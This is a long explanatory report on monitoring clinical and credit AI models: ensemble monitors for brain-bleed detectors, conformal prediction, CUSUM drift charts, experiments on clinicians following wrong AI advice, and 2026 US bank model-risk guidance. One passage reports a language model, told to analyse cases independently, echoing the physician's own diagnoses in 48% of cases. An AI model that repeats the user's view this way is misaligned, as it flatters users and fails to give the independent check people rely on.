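Test cases can show a hospital how often a model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient's scan. One product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. It gives only a yes or no and points to suspicious images. The vendor doesn't disclose how the product works, so the radiologist has to decide which answers to doubt without seeing a probability.

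A missed bleed can do serious harm. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) gives the example of a suspected stroke. Doctors scan the patient to rule out a bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug would make a bleed worse.

### A committee of five models

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a monitor for closed products that they built at Stanford University. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model works in four steps:

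1. Engineers train five neural networks of different designs to detect brain bleeds.
2. Each network reads the same scan as the product and gives its own yes or no.
3. The software counts how many of the five agree with the product.
4. The count sets a confidence level, which guides how closely the radiologist checks the product's answer.

In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey describes the levels as green, yellow and red. Green means more confidence than usual in the product, and yellow means about the usual amount. On red, the radiologist can disregard the product and read the scan conventionally.

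| Product's answer | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The San Diego hospital compared repeated answers from one language model, so anything the model had learned wrongly affected all of them. The Stanford team used five separately trained networks, which are more likely to make different mistakes. It trained them on 18,370 scans from a public competition and tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own hospital, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

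The product gave 592 wrong answers, and 532 of them were missed bleeds. Its sensitivity was only 60%. The table splits the product's answers by whether the five networks agreed.

| Product's answer | Five networks | Scans | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All agree | 653 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed | At least one disagrees | 190 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed | All agree | 964 | 117 | 12% |
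| No bleed | At least one disagrees | 1,112 | 415 | 37% |

Disagreement among the networks is therefore a useful sign of error. Overall, the product was wrong on 35% of the scans where the networks disagreed at all and on 9% of the rest. They tended to disagree about faint bleeds and about things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits or tumours.

The colours don't make full use of this information. A "no bleed" answer turns red only if all five networks detect a bleed, and the study's published rates imply this happened for about a fifth of the missed bleeds. Another 22% were green. The rest, about 60%, were yellow, which gives the radiologist no particular reason to look again.

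### False alarms at different base rates

A false alarm here is a red flag on a correct answer. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate base rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers per 10,000 scans.

| Base rate | Wrong "bleed" answers flagged | False alarms on "bleed" answers | Missed bleeds flagged | False alarms on "no bleed" answers |
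|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84 | 89 | 229 | 110 |
| 15% | 98 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 113 | 14 | 37 | 140 |

As with sepsis alerts, when bleeds are rarer, a larger share of the product's "bleed" answers are wrong, so red flags on them are more often justified. Red flags on "no bleed" answers are justified less often, because there are fewer missed bleeds.

Fang and colleagues conclude that at base rates of 15% and 5%, the unnecessary reviews caused by flags on "no bleed" answers outweigh the gain in accuracy. But they compare the percentage of unnecessary reviews with the relative improvement in accuracy, which have different denominators. The monitor looks better when the flags are counted. At a base rate of 15%, close to the 16.7% that the hospital measured across 8,935 scans in 2024, nearly half of these flags would point to a missed bleed. Even at 5%, about one in five would, and many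 radiologists would surely recheck five scans to find one bleed.

These counts rest on the study's assumption that a radiologist who checks a flagged scan always gets it right. They also credit the monitor with bleeds that the radiologist might have found anyway. The study applied the monitor to past scans and did not test whether it changed what radiologists did.

### When every model misses the same bleed

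In 138 cases, all five networks agreed with a wrong answer from the product. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* calls this a small minority, 4% of cases, but that is a share of all scans, including those the product read correctly. All five networks agreed with 23% of the product's errors, and most of these were missed bleeds.

If the five networks made their mistakes independently, they would be very unlikely to all agree on so many errors. For example, if each missed 30% of the bleeds that the product misses, all five would miss the same one only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), compared with 22% in the study. To reach 22%, each would have to miss 74% of those bleeds. It is more likely that some bleeds are too faint for any of these models to detect.

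When the monitor and the detector make the same mistake, the monitor reports high confidence in a wrong reading, and radiologists already tend to defer to wrong readings. The vendor may have trained its product on the same public scans, which would make shared mistakes more likely, but the researchers could not confirm this. They suggest training the networks on artificial scans of difficult cases but have not yet tried it.

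The method also needs labelled scans for each new task, though perhaps not very many. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains level off at about a quarter of the training data, roughly 4,600 scans. The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital would need to check the error rate at each colour for different groups of its own patients.

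### The detector's own probability and conformal prediction

A detector that reports a probability offers a simpler warning, because the hospital can send uncertain scans for closer review. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) examined this use of a bleed detector's confidence score on 2,960 scans. However, the chest X-ray and intensive care experiments showed that a model can stay confident on cases unlike its training data. A committee of separately trained networks has some advantage on such cases, because the networks may give different answers even if each is confident.

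Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a stated error rate. Suppose a hospital wants an error rate of 5% and has 99 scans with a known bleed and 99 without one. It runs the detector on each scan to get the probability of a bleed. The fifth-lowest probability among the scans with a bleed is 12%, and the fifth-highest among those without one is 40%.

For a new scan, the set includes "bleed" if the model's probability of a bleed is at least 12%, and "no bleed" if that probability is at most 40%. A scan at 8% gets only "no bleed", one at 70% gets only "bleed", and one at 25% gets both, which shows the radiologist that the output doesn't rule out either answer.

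The 5% comes from ranking the scans by the model's probability of a bleed. If a new scan with a bleed resembles the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set excludes "bleed" only if the scan lands in the five lowest places, so it leaves out the right answer 5% of the time.

This argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new and old scans could swap places without changing the statistics. Drift breaks this assumption, so if a new scanner makes small bleeds look fainter, 15% of bleeds might score below 12%, which would make the true error rate three times the stated one. This version of the method still works if only the proportion of scans with bleeds changes, because it ranks scans with and without bleeds separately. Dolin and colleagues consider exchangeability fragile in healthcare, where cases from the same hospital or period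 are often related. They add that the sets grow only after a shift has begun to affect predictions, and don't show what kind of drift has occurred.

Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, tested a form of conformal prediction on head scans from New Delhi. They called a scan challenging if three radiologists had disagreed about it. The method flagged 6,837 of 6,856 image slices from challenging scans and none of the 1,545 test slices on which the radiologists had agreed. But they had chosen their thresholds using those same 1,545 slices, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new slices.

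This method needs the detector's scores, so a hospital can't use it on a closed product that gives only yes-or-no answers. The Ensemble Monitoring Model needs only those answers. It doesn't guarantee an error rate, but drift can still mislead its users, because the 12% error rate for a green "no bleed" result was also measured on past scans.

### CUSUM charts for gradual change

A radiologist who sees a few more red flags than usual can't tell whether the detector is getting worse. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement between the models over days, weeks or months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits this task because it adds up small deviations that would look unremarkable on any single day:

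S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the value on day t, such as the percentage of scans with a red flag, and m is its average during a stable period. The allowance k is the amount by which x(t) can exceed m before the sum grows. S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it. The chart gives an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold, h. A second chart detects falls by adding m − k − x(t) each day instead.

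Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). Suppose a hospital normally sees red flags on 10% of its scans, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between days. Then m is 10, k is 1.5 and h is 12. Suppose also that the rate rises from day 4.

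| Day | x(t) | x(t) − m − k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 16 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.5 | 13.5 (alarm) |

The CUSUM chart signals on the fifth day of the change. A chart that tested each day separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would not have signaled, because no day rose above 19%. With h at 9, the CUSUM chart would have signaled on day 7, but it would also give more false alarms. With h at 15, it would not have signaled by day 8.

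In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested a CUSUM chart on a breast cancer detector. They monitored the share of scans that the detector called negative, which requires no outcome labels. After a sudden shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the chart gave an alarm within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

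*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, the group's earlier simulation study, shows the trade-off between speed and false alarms more clearly. The larger change below came from applying a noise filter to mammograms, and the smaller one from randomly generated numbers. All changes, allowances and thresholds are in standard deviations.

| Size of change | k | h | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
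|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 days | 285 days |
| 1.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 days | 990 days |
| 1.6 | 1 | 4 | 7 days | 14,979 days |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 184 days | 8,197 days |

For the larger change, raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection by one day but makes false alarms less than a third as frequent, which is a good trade-off. An allowance of 1 is a poor choice for the smaller change because it subtracts more each day than the drift adds, so an alarm occurs only after a run of unusually high or low days. The figure of 14,979 days is very uncertain because it is based on only about four false alarms in the whole simulation.

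A higher threshold can also make the chart miss a change altogether. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on clinical risk models. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods, and the chart detected 38 of the 48 shifts instead of 41. The average delay excludes missed shifts, so it understates how much the higher threshold impairs detection.

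Hospitals can choose k and h with DIDSR's *AIM-CU*, a free tool developed at the FDA, instead of by trial and error. It calculates settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept and estimates the resulting detection delay. The tool still needs a stable starting period. If the detector is already making many mistakes during that period, the chart will treat that error rate as normal.

An alarm without labels may also reflect a change in the patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, partly addressed this by adjusting for age and sex when they monitored two commercial chest X-ray products. Their chart adds evidence after every scan. When it looks for a doubling of the odds of a positive answer, the step is:

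- ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a positive answer
- ln(1 / (1 + p)) after a negative answer

Here p is the expected probability of a positive answer for a patient of that age and sex. If p is 10%, a positive answer adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50%, a positive answer adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. An older group of patients would therefore cause fewer false alarms, but a rise in disease among people of the same age and sex could still look like a fault in the product.

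The products' outputs were mostly stable at one hospital trust. Luis and colleagues could not report the same analysis for the other trust because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late.

### Formal tests and the cost of labels

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with formal hypothesis tests, which limit the risk of a false alarm in advance. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest drop the hospital will tolerate, the test compares two hypotheses:

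- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (any drop is tolerable)
- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the drop is too large)

The hospital has to decide what counts as harm before it sees the data, so a large hospital doesn't have to act on a tiny drop in performance just because it has enough cases to measure it. Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics without statistical guarantees, which seems a little harsh, since AIM-CU also starts from an acceptable false-alarm rate. False alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do with input checks. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is up to 46%.

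Some tests need only the model's outputs. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated drift at four sites that used the same model. A test on the pooled outputs detected 55% of the drift, while separate tests that compared each site with its own past detected 86%. The separate tests also gave more false alarms, flagging 14% of the batches without drift, compared with 7% for the pooled test.

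Tests of accuracy need many more labels when a condition is rare. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 155 confirmed bleeds from each period if it tolerates no drop, or about 620 if it tolerates a drop of 5 points. At Stanford's base rate of 16.7%, the hospital would have to label around 930 or 3,700 scans per period to find that many bleeds.

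Radiologists already write a report on every scan, which can reduce the work of checking a detector. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) used these reports to check a commercial bleed detector on 52,719 scans from one year. Three trainee doctors labelled 500 of the reports, and senior radiologists settled the labels for 100 of those. The researchers adjusted a language model's instructions using the other 400 and tested the model on these 100. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model then labelled the remaining reports, so people read fewer than 1% of all the reports for the study.

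The language model can recover only what a radiologist wrote. If the radiologist saw the detector's wrong answer and accepted it, the report would contain the same error. To find such cases, a hospital needs experts to reread a sample of scans without seeing the report or the detector's answer.

Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative cases, such as those on which models disagree. This finds errors faster, but a hospital that labelled only disagreements would get a misleading error rate. In the Stanford data, it would have estimated 35% when the true rate was 20%, and it would never have seen the 117 missed bleeds on which all the models agreed.

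A better plan is to sample both groups at random. Experts who labelled 100 scans from each group would expect to find about 35 errors where the models disagreed and about 9 where they agreed. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all scans (45% and 55%) gives an overall error rate of about 20%. The 9 errors would also be direct evidence of a shared blind spot.

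## Whether staff notice wrong advice: experiments with clinicians and lenders

The Stanford monitor can flag a doubtful scan, but the radiologist still has to find the mistake. To learn how often doctors catch confident errors, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice. In most of these experiments, the doctors followed a large share of it.

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's advice. It produces two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which looks for a similar tendency in language models. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by treating a patient for pneumonia because the software reported it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

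*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Mammograms with wrong or missing suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

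| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right wouldn't discover that some were much better than others at rejecting the software's errors. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made unaided.

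A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. Experience seems to give at least some protection, but 30 readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune.

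In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

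Eye tracking showed that the readers also fixated slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. That drop is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

The same readers became better at dismissing false findings. When the tool marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% unaided. Both changes could have occurred because readers were generally more reluctant to recall women in the second round. The readers' sensitivity on cancers that the tool flagged would help rule this out. If the result holds, a tool that misses cancers is more dangerous than one that raises false alarms, because readers can inspect a marked spot and reject it.

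### When explanations help

A heat map showing which parts of an image influenced a model's output might help a doctor recognise bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses from nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw heat maps with the model's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

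The clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

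The harm from the biased advice was about four times the benefit from the good advice. Based on the results without heat maps, such a model would still help on average if its advice were this misleading in fewer than about one in five cases. But at a hospital where the misleading cases were all elderly patients, those patients would bear all of the harm.

A more recent experiment in Milan found that heat maps did help. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. The researchers had falsified 30% of the AI's outputs without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the false output in 65 of 180 readings (36%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Heat maps cut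 this rate to about 17%.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that could explain the difference. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A breast radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether it contains a tumour. A hospital doctor who sees a highlighted spine has to work out that the model is using bone density as a clue to age, and age as a clue to pneumonia. Familiarity may also explain part of the Milan result, because the same six radiologists read the same mammograms in every condition.

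### Language-model advice with planted errors

A language model gives its reasons in fluent text, which takes longer to check than a spot on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

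The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed-advice group's first choice was correct in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

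*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who read them, then in roughly four in ten cases, reading an error led a participant to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right. This estimate is rough because some of the harm may have come from physicians who noticed an error and then distrusted correct advice on other cases.

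The course did not prevent the problem. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the problem.

The same team then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The trial involved 72 physicians with AI training and six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group was also told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated these case ratings and traffic lights by averaging the ratings of three language models from different developers.

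The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the errors lowered scores as much as in the first trial, where the adjusted difference was 14 points, the warnings prevented about half of that loss. The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so it's unclear which of them helped.

The benefit could be smaller in practice. A person had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make them too. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, which would produce a green light. Stanford's five networks agreed in the same way on the bleeds they all missed.

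### Citations and a model's own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used errors the model made itself instead of planted ones. The model, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers, and could then change their own answers.

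Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which CORA's advice could have improved or worsened the result.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
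| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was sensible on average. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when at least two of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But about 11 of its 24 wrong answers had apparent support. On errors like these, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times out of three.

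The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the direction of causation is uncertain. A physician who found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to read the citation as supporting it, even though the instructions were to judge the two separately.

### Lenders who adjust a model's recommendation

Researchers have done less of this work in credit, and the studies mostly measure whether people improve on a model rather than whether they catch planted errors. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to lenders, who decide each month how much their business customers may buy on credit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to adjust the machine's score.

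Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, summarises the result as a larger fall in late payments and larger sales orders after lenders departed from the recommended credit line. This suggests that the lenders had information about their customers that the model lacked. However, the lenders chose when to use the slider, so the customers whose credit they adjusted may have differed from the rest in other ways. The random assignment gives a fair comparison between lenders with and without the slider, but not between adjusted and unadjusted accounts.

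Two newer studies support the idea that people can add information. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied an online small-business lender whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit a standard data field, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

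*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a car lender in which automated decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human decisions were much worse on risky and complicated ones, where a manager might have expected experienced staff to be most useful.

A lender has good reason to allow an override when an officer can name a fact the model did not have. An officer who only weighs the same income and debt figures differently is more likely to add noise, particularly if a bonus depends on approving loans. Asking for a written reason would let the lender compare the two kinds of override later. It could check approvals against repayments, but it could not check refusals because of selective labels: it does not observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

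### How far the experiments apply to ordinary work

The planted errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate. About 30% of the suggestions in the mammography experiments were wrong, as were half of the recommendations shown to the groups that received errors in the Pakistani trials. The participants also knew that no patient would be harmed, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work. For both reasons, the results are poor estimates of how often staff follow wrong advice in practice.

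Experiments with frequent errors don't necessarily overestimate how often staff miss wrong advice. People who see many errors may become suspicious, whereas a doctor whose software has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to doubt the next answer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. He was talking about cancers, which are present in roughly 0.4% of North American screening cases, but the same may well be true of wrong advice. If a tool missed one cancer in ten, a reader would see such a case about four times in every 10,000 mammograms.

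Evidence from real screening suggests that radiologists can also be too sceptical of AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, an AI tool worked alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that the clinicians recalled 4.6% of women when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists seemed to agree with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. Automation bias and excessive doubt can therefore occur in the same department, and a general instruction to trust the software less would reduce the bias but increase the doubt.

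Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how using AI every day changes people. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% for procedures done without AI. A change in patients or season could explain part of the drop. If the drop reflects lost skill, staff who use AI would gradually get worse at noticing its mistakes.

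### What override rates can show

Hospitals and lenders can easily count how often staff reject a model's advice, and the number is available the same day. It mixes three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, c is the share of wrong advice that staff reject, and r is the share of correct advice they reject. The figures in the table are invented.

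| Situation | e | c | r | Override rate | Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% | 2% |
| The model gets worse | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15.0% | 4% |
| The model gets worse and staff check less | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12.0% | 7% |
| Staff become more sceptical of good advice | 5% | 60% | 13% | 15.4% | 2% |

In the third row, more than three times as many errors get through as at the start, but the override rate is slightly lower. The second and fourth rows look almost the same to a monitoring team, although only one of them involves drift.

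An override doesn't always mean that the model was wrong, as was also the case with the tetanus alerts in Ho Chi Minh City. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners rejected correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. They rejected wrong advice and got the diagnosis right in about 5%, so roughly three out of four rejections were mistakes.

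Agreement with wrong advice is just as hard to interpret. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counts any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even though some trainees would have made the same mistake alone. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers rated 23 of 30 scans above "unremarkable" when the AI reported a false finding, and 11 of 30 without the AI. The AI's effect was the difference of 12 scans, so counting all 23 as deference would nearly double the estimate.

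Override rates are more useful when a team also knows the model's error rate from a checked sample. If 10% of the advice is wrong and staff override only 1% of all advice, they accept at least nine out of ten errors, even if every override is correct. A sudden rise in overrides at one site or for one type of patient is also a good reason to check a sample of those cases. Sánchez suggests tracking disagreement alongside regular tests of how well staff perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these measures predict harm.

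### Recording one's own judgement first

A common proposal is to make staff commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but the newer medical experiments give it only weak support. In Milan, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first followed false outputs 36.1% of the time. When they read the mammogram themselves first, they still changed to the false answer 33.9% of the time. CORA's users also recorded an answer first, and they abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong.

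Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after writing down their own answer. Their randomised trial used 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The AI-first group scored 85% and the answer-first group scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did better than the 75% that physicians scored before seeing any AI advice. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial measured the quality of the final answers and not how often physicians caught a mistake.

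In the same trial, the researchers told the language model giving a second opinion to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Even so, when the prompt contained that answer, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it did not. A model that repeats the physician's view is unlikely to correct it. Hospitals can avoid this repetition by having the software save its analysis before it receives the physician's.

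Having staff record their own answer before they see the advice may do little to prevent errors, but it gives a monitoring team better data than a count of overrides. Once the outcome is known, the team can calculate how often staff gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and how often they accepted a correction. The team would need many recorded decisions, because the physician was right and the system wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA experiment. At that rate, a hospital would have to record about 1,500 decisions to observe 100 such cases. CORA was wrong on about one question in eight, so a hospital whose model was wrong on one in fifty would need roughly six times as many decisions.

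## What banks and hospitals must monitor, and what they do

US regulators advise large banks to monitor their models and compare predictions with outcomes, but they don't prescribe any particular check or schedule. Makers of medical devices have firmer duties, mostly to report harm after it happens. Regulators leave much of the decision about what to monitor to each lender and hospital.

### The American bank guidance of April 2026

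On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued the original, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, had adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers complex methods, including credit scoring models, that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules.

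The agencies describe two main checks on a model in use. In ongoing monitoring, a bank evaluates whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, customers, data or markets. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example, predicted defaults with actual defaults. If errors keep exceeding limits the bank has set, the agencies suggest it consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

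The bank chooses the measure, the limit and the frequency. It could therefore track only the AUROC, which would not have revealed the poor calibration of the 2013 LendingClub models.

The agencies also let the form of outcomes analysis vary with the available data. A bank that has to wait a year for default data could reasonably use early missed payments in the meantime.

How much work a bank should put into a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines the size of the business it affects with its purpose. A model that prices a $5 billion loan book would get far more scrutiny than one that decides which customers receive a leaflet. A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than list it, monitor its performance and check whether it is becoming more important.

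The agencies define model risk by its financial consequences and give financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions as examples. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include applicants whom a model wrongly refuses. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still give little attention to such errors, which selective labels already make hard to see.

Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code and training data secret. The agencies consider it sound practice to validate and monitor these models anyway, and to compare their outputs with outcomes. A bank can make that comparison without seeing inside the model, because it needs only the scores and its own repayment records. But the comparison is too slow to catch short-lived faults like the Equifax error.

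### Which banks it covers and how far it binds them

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The agencies describe this limit differently. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance generally doesn't apply to banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to the same limits. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards for any bank.

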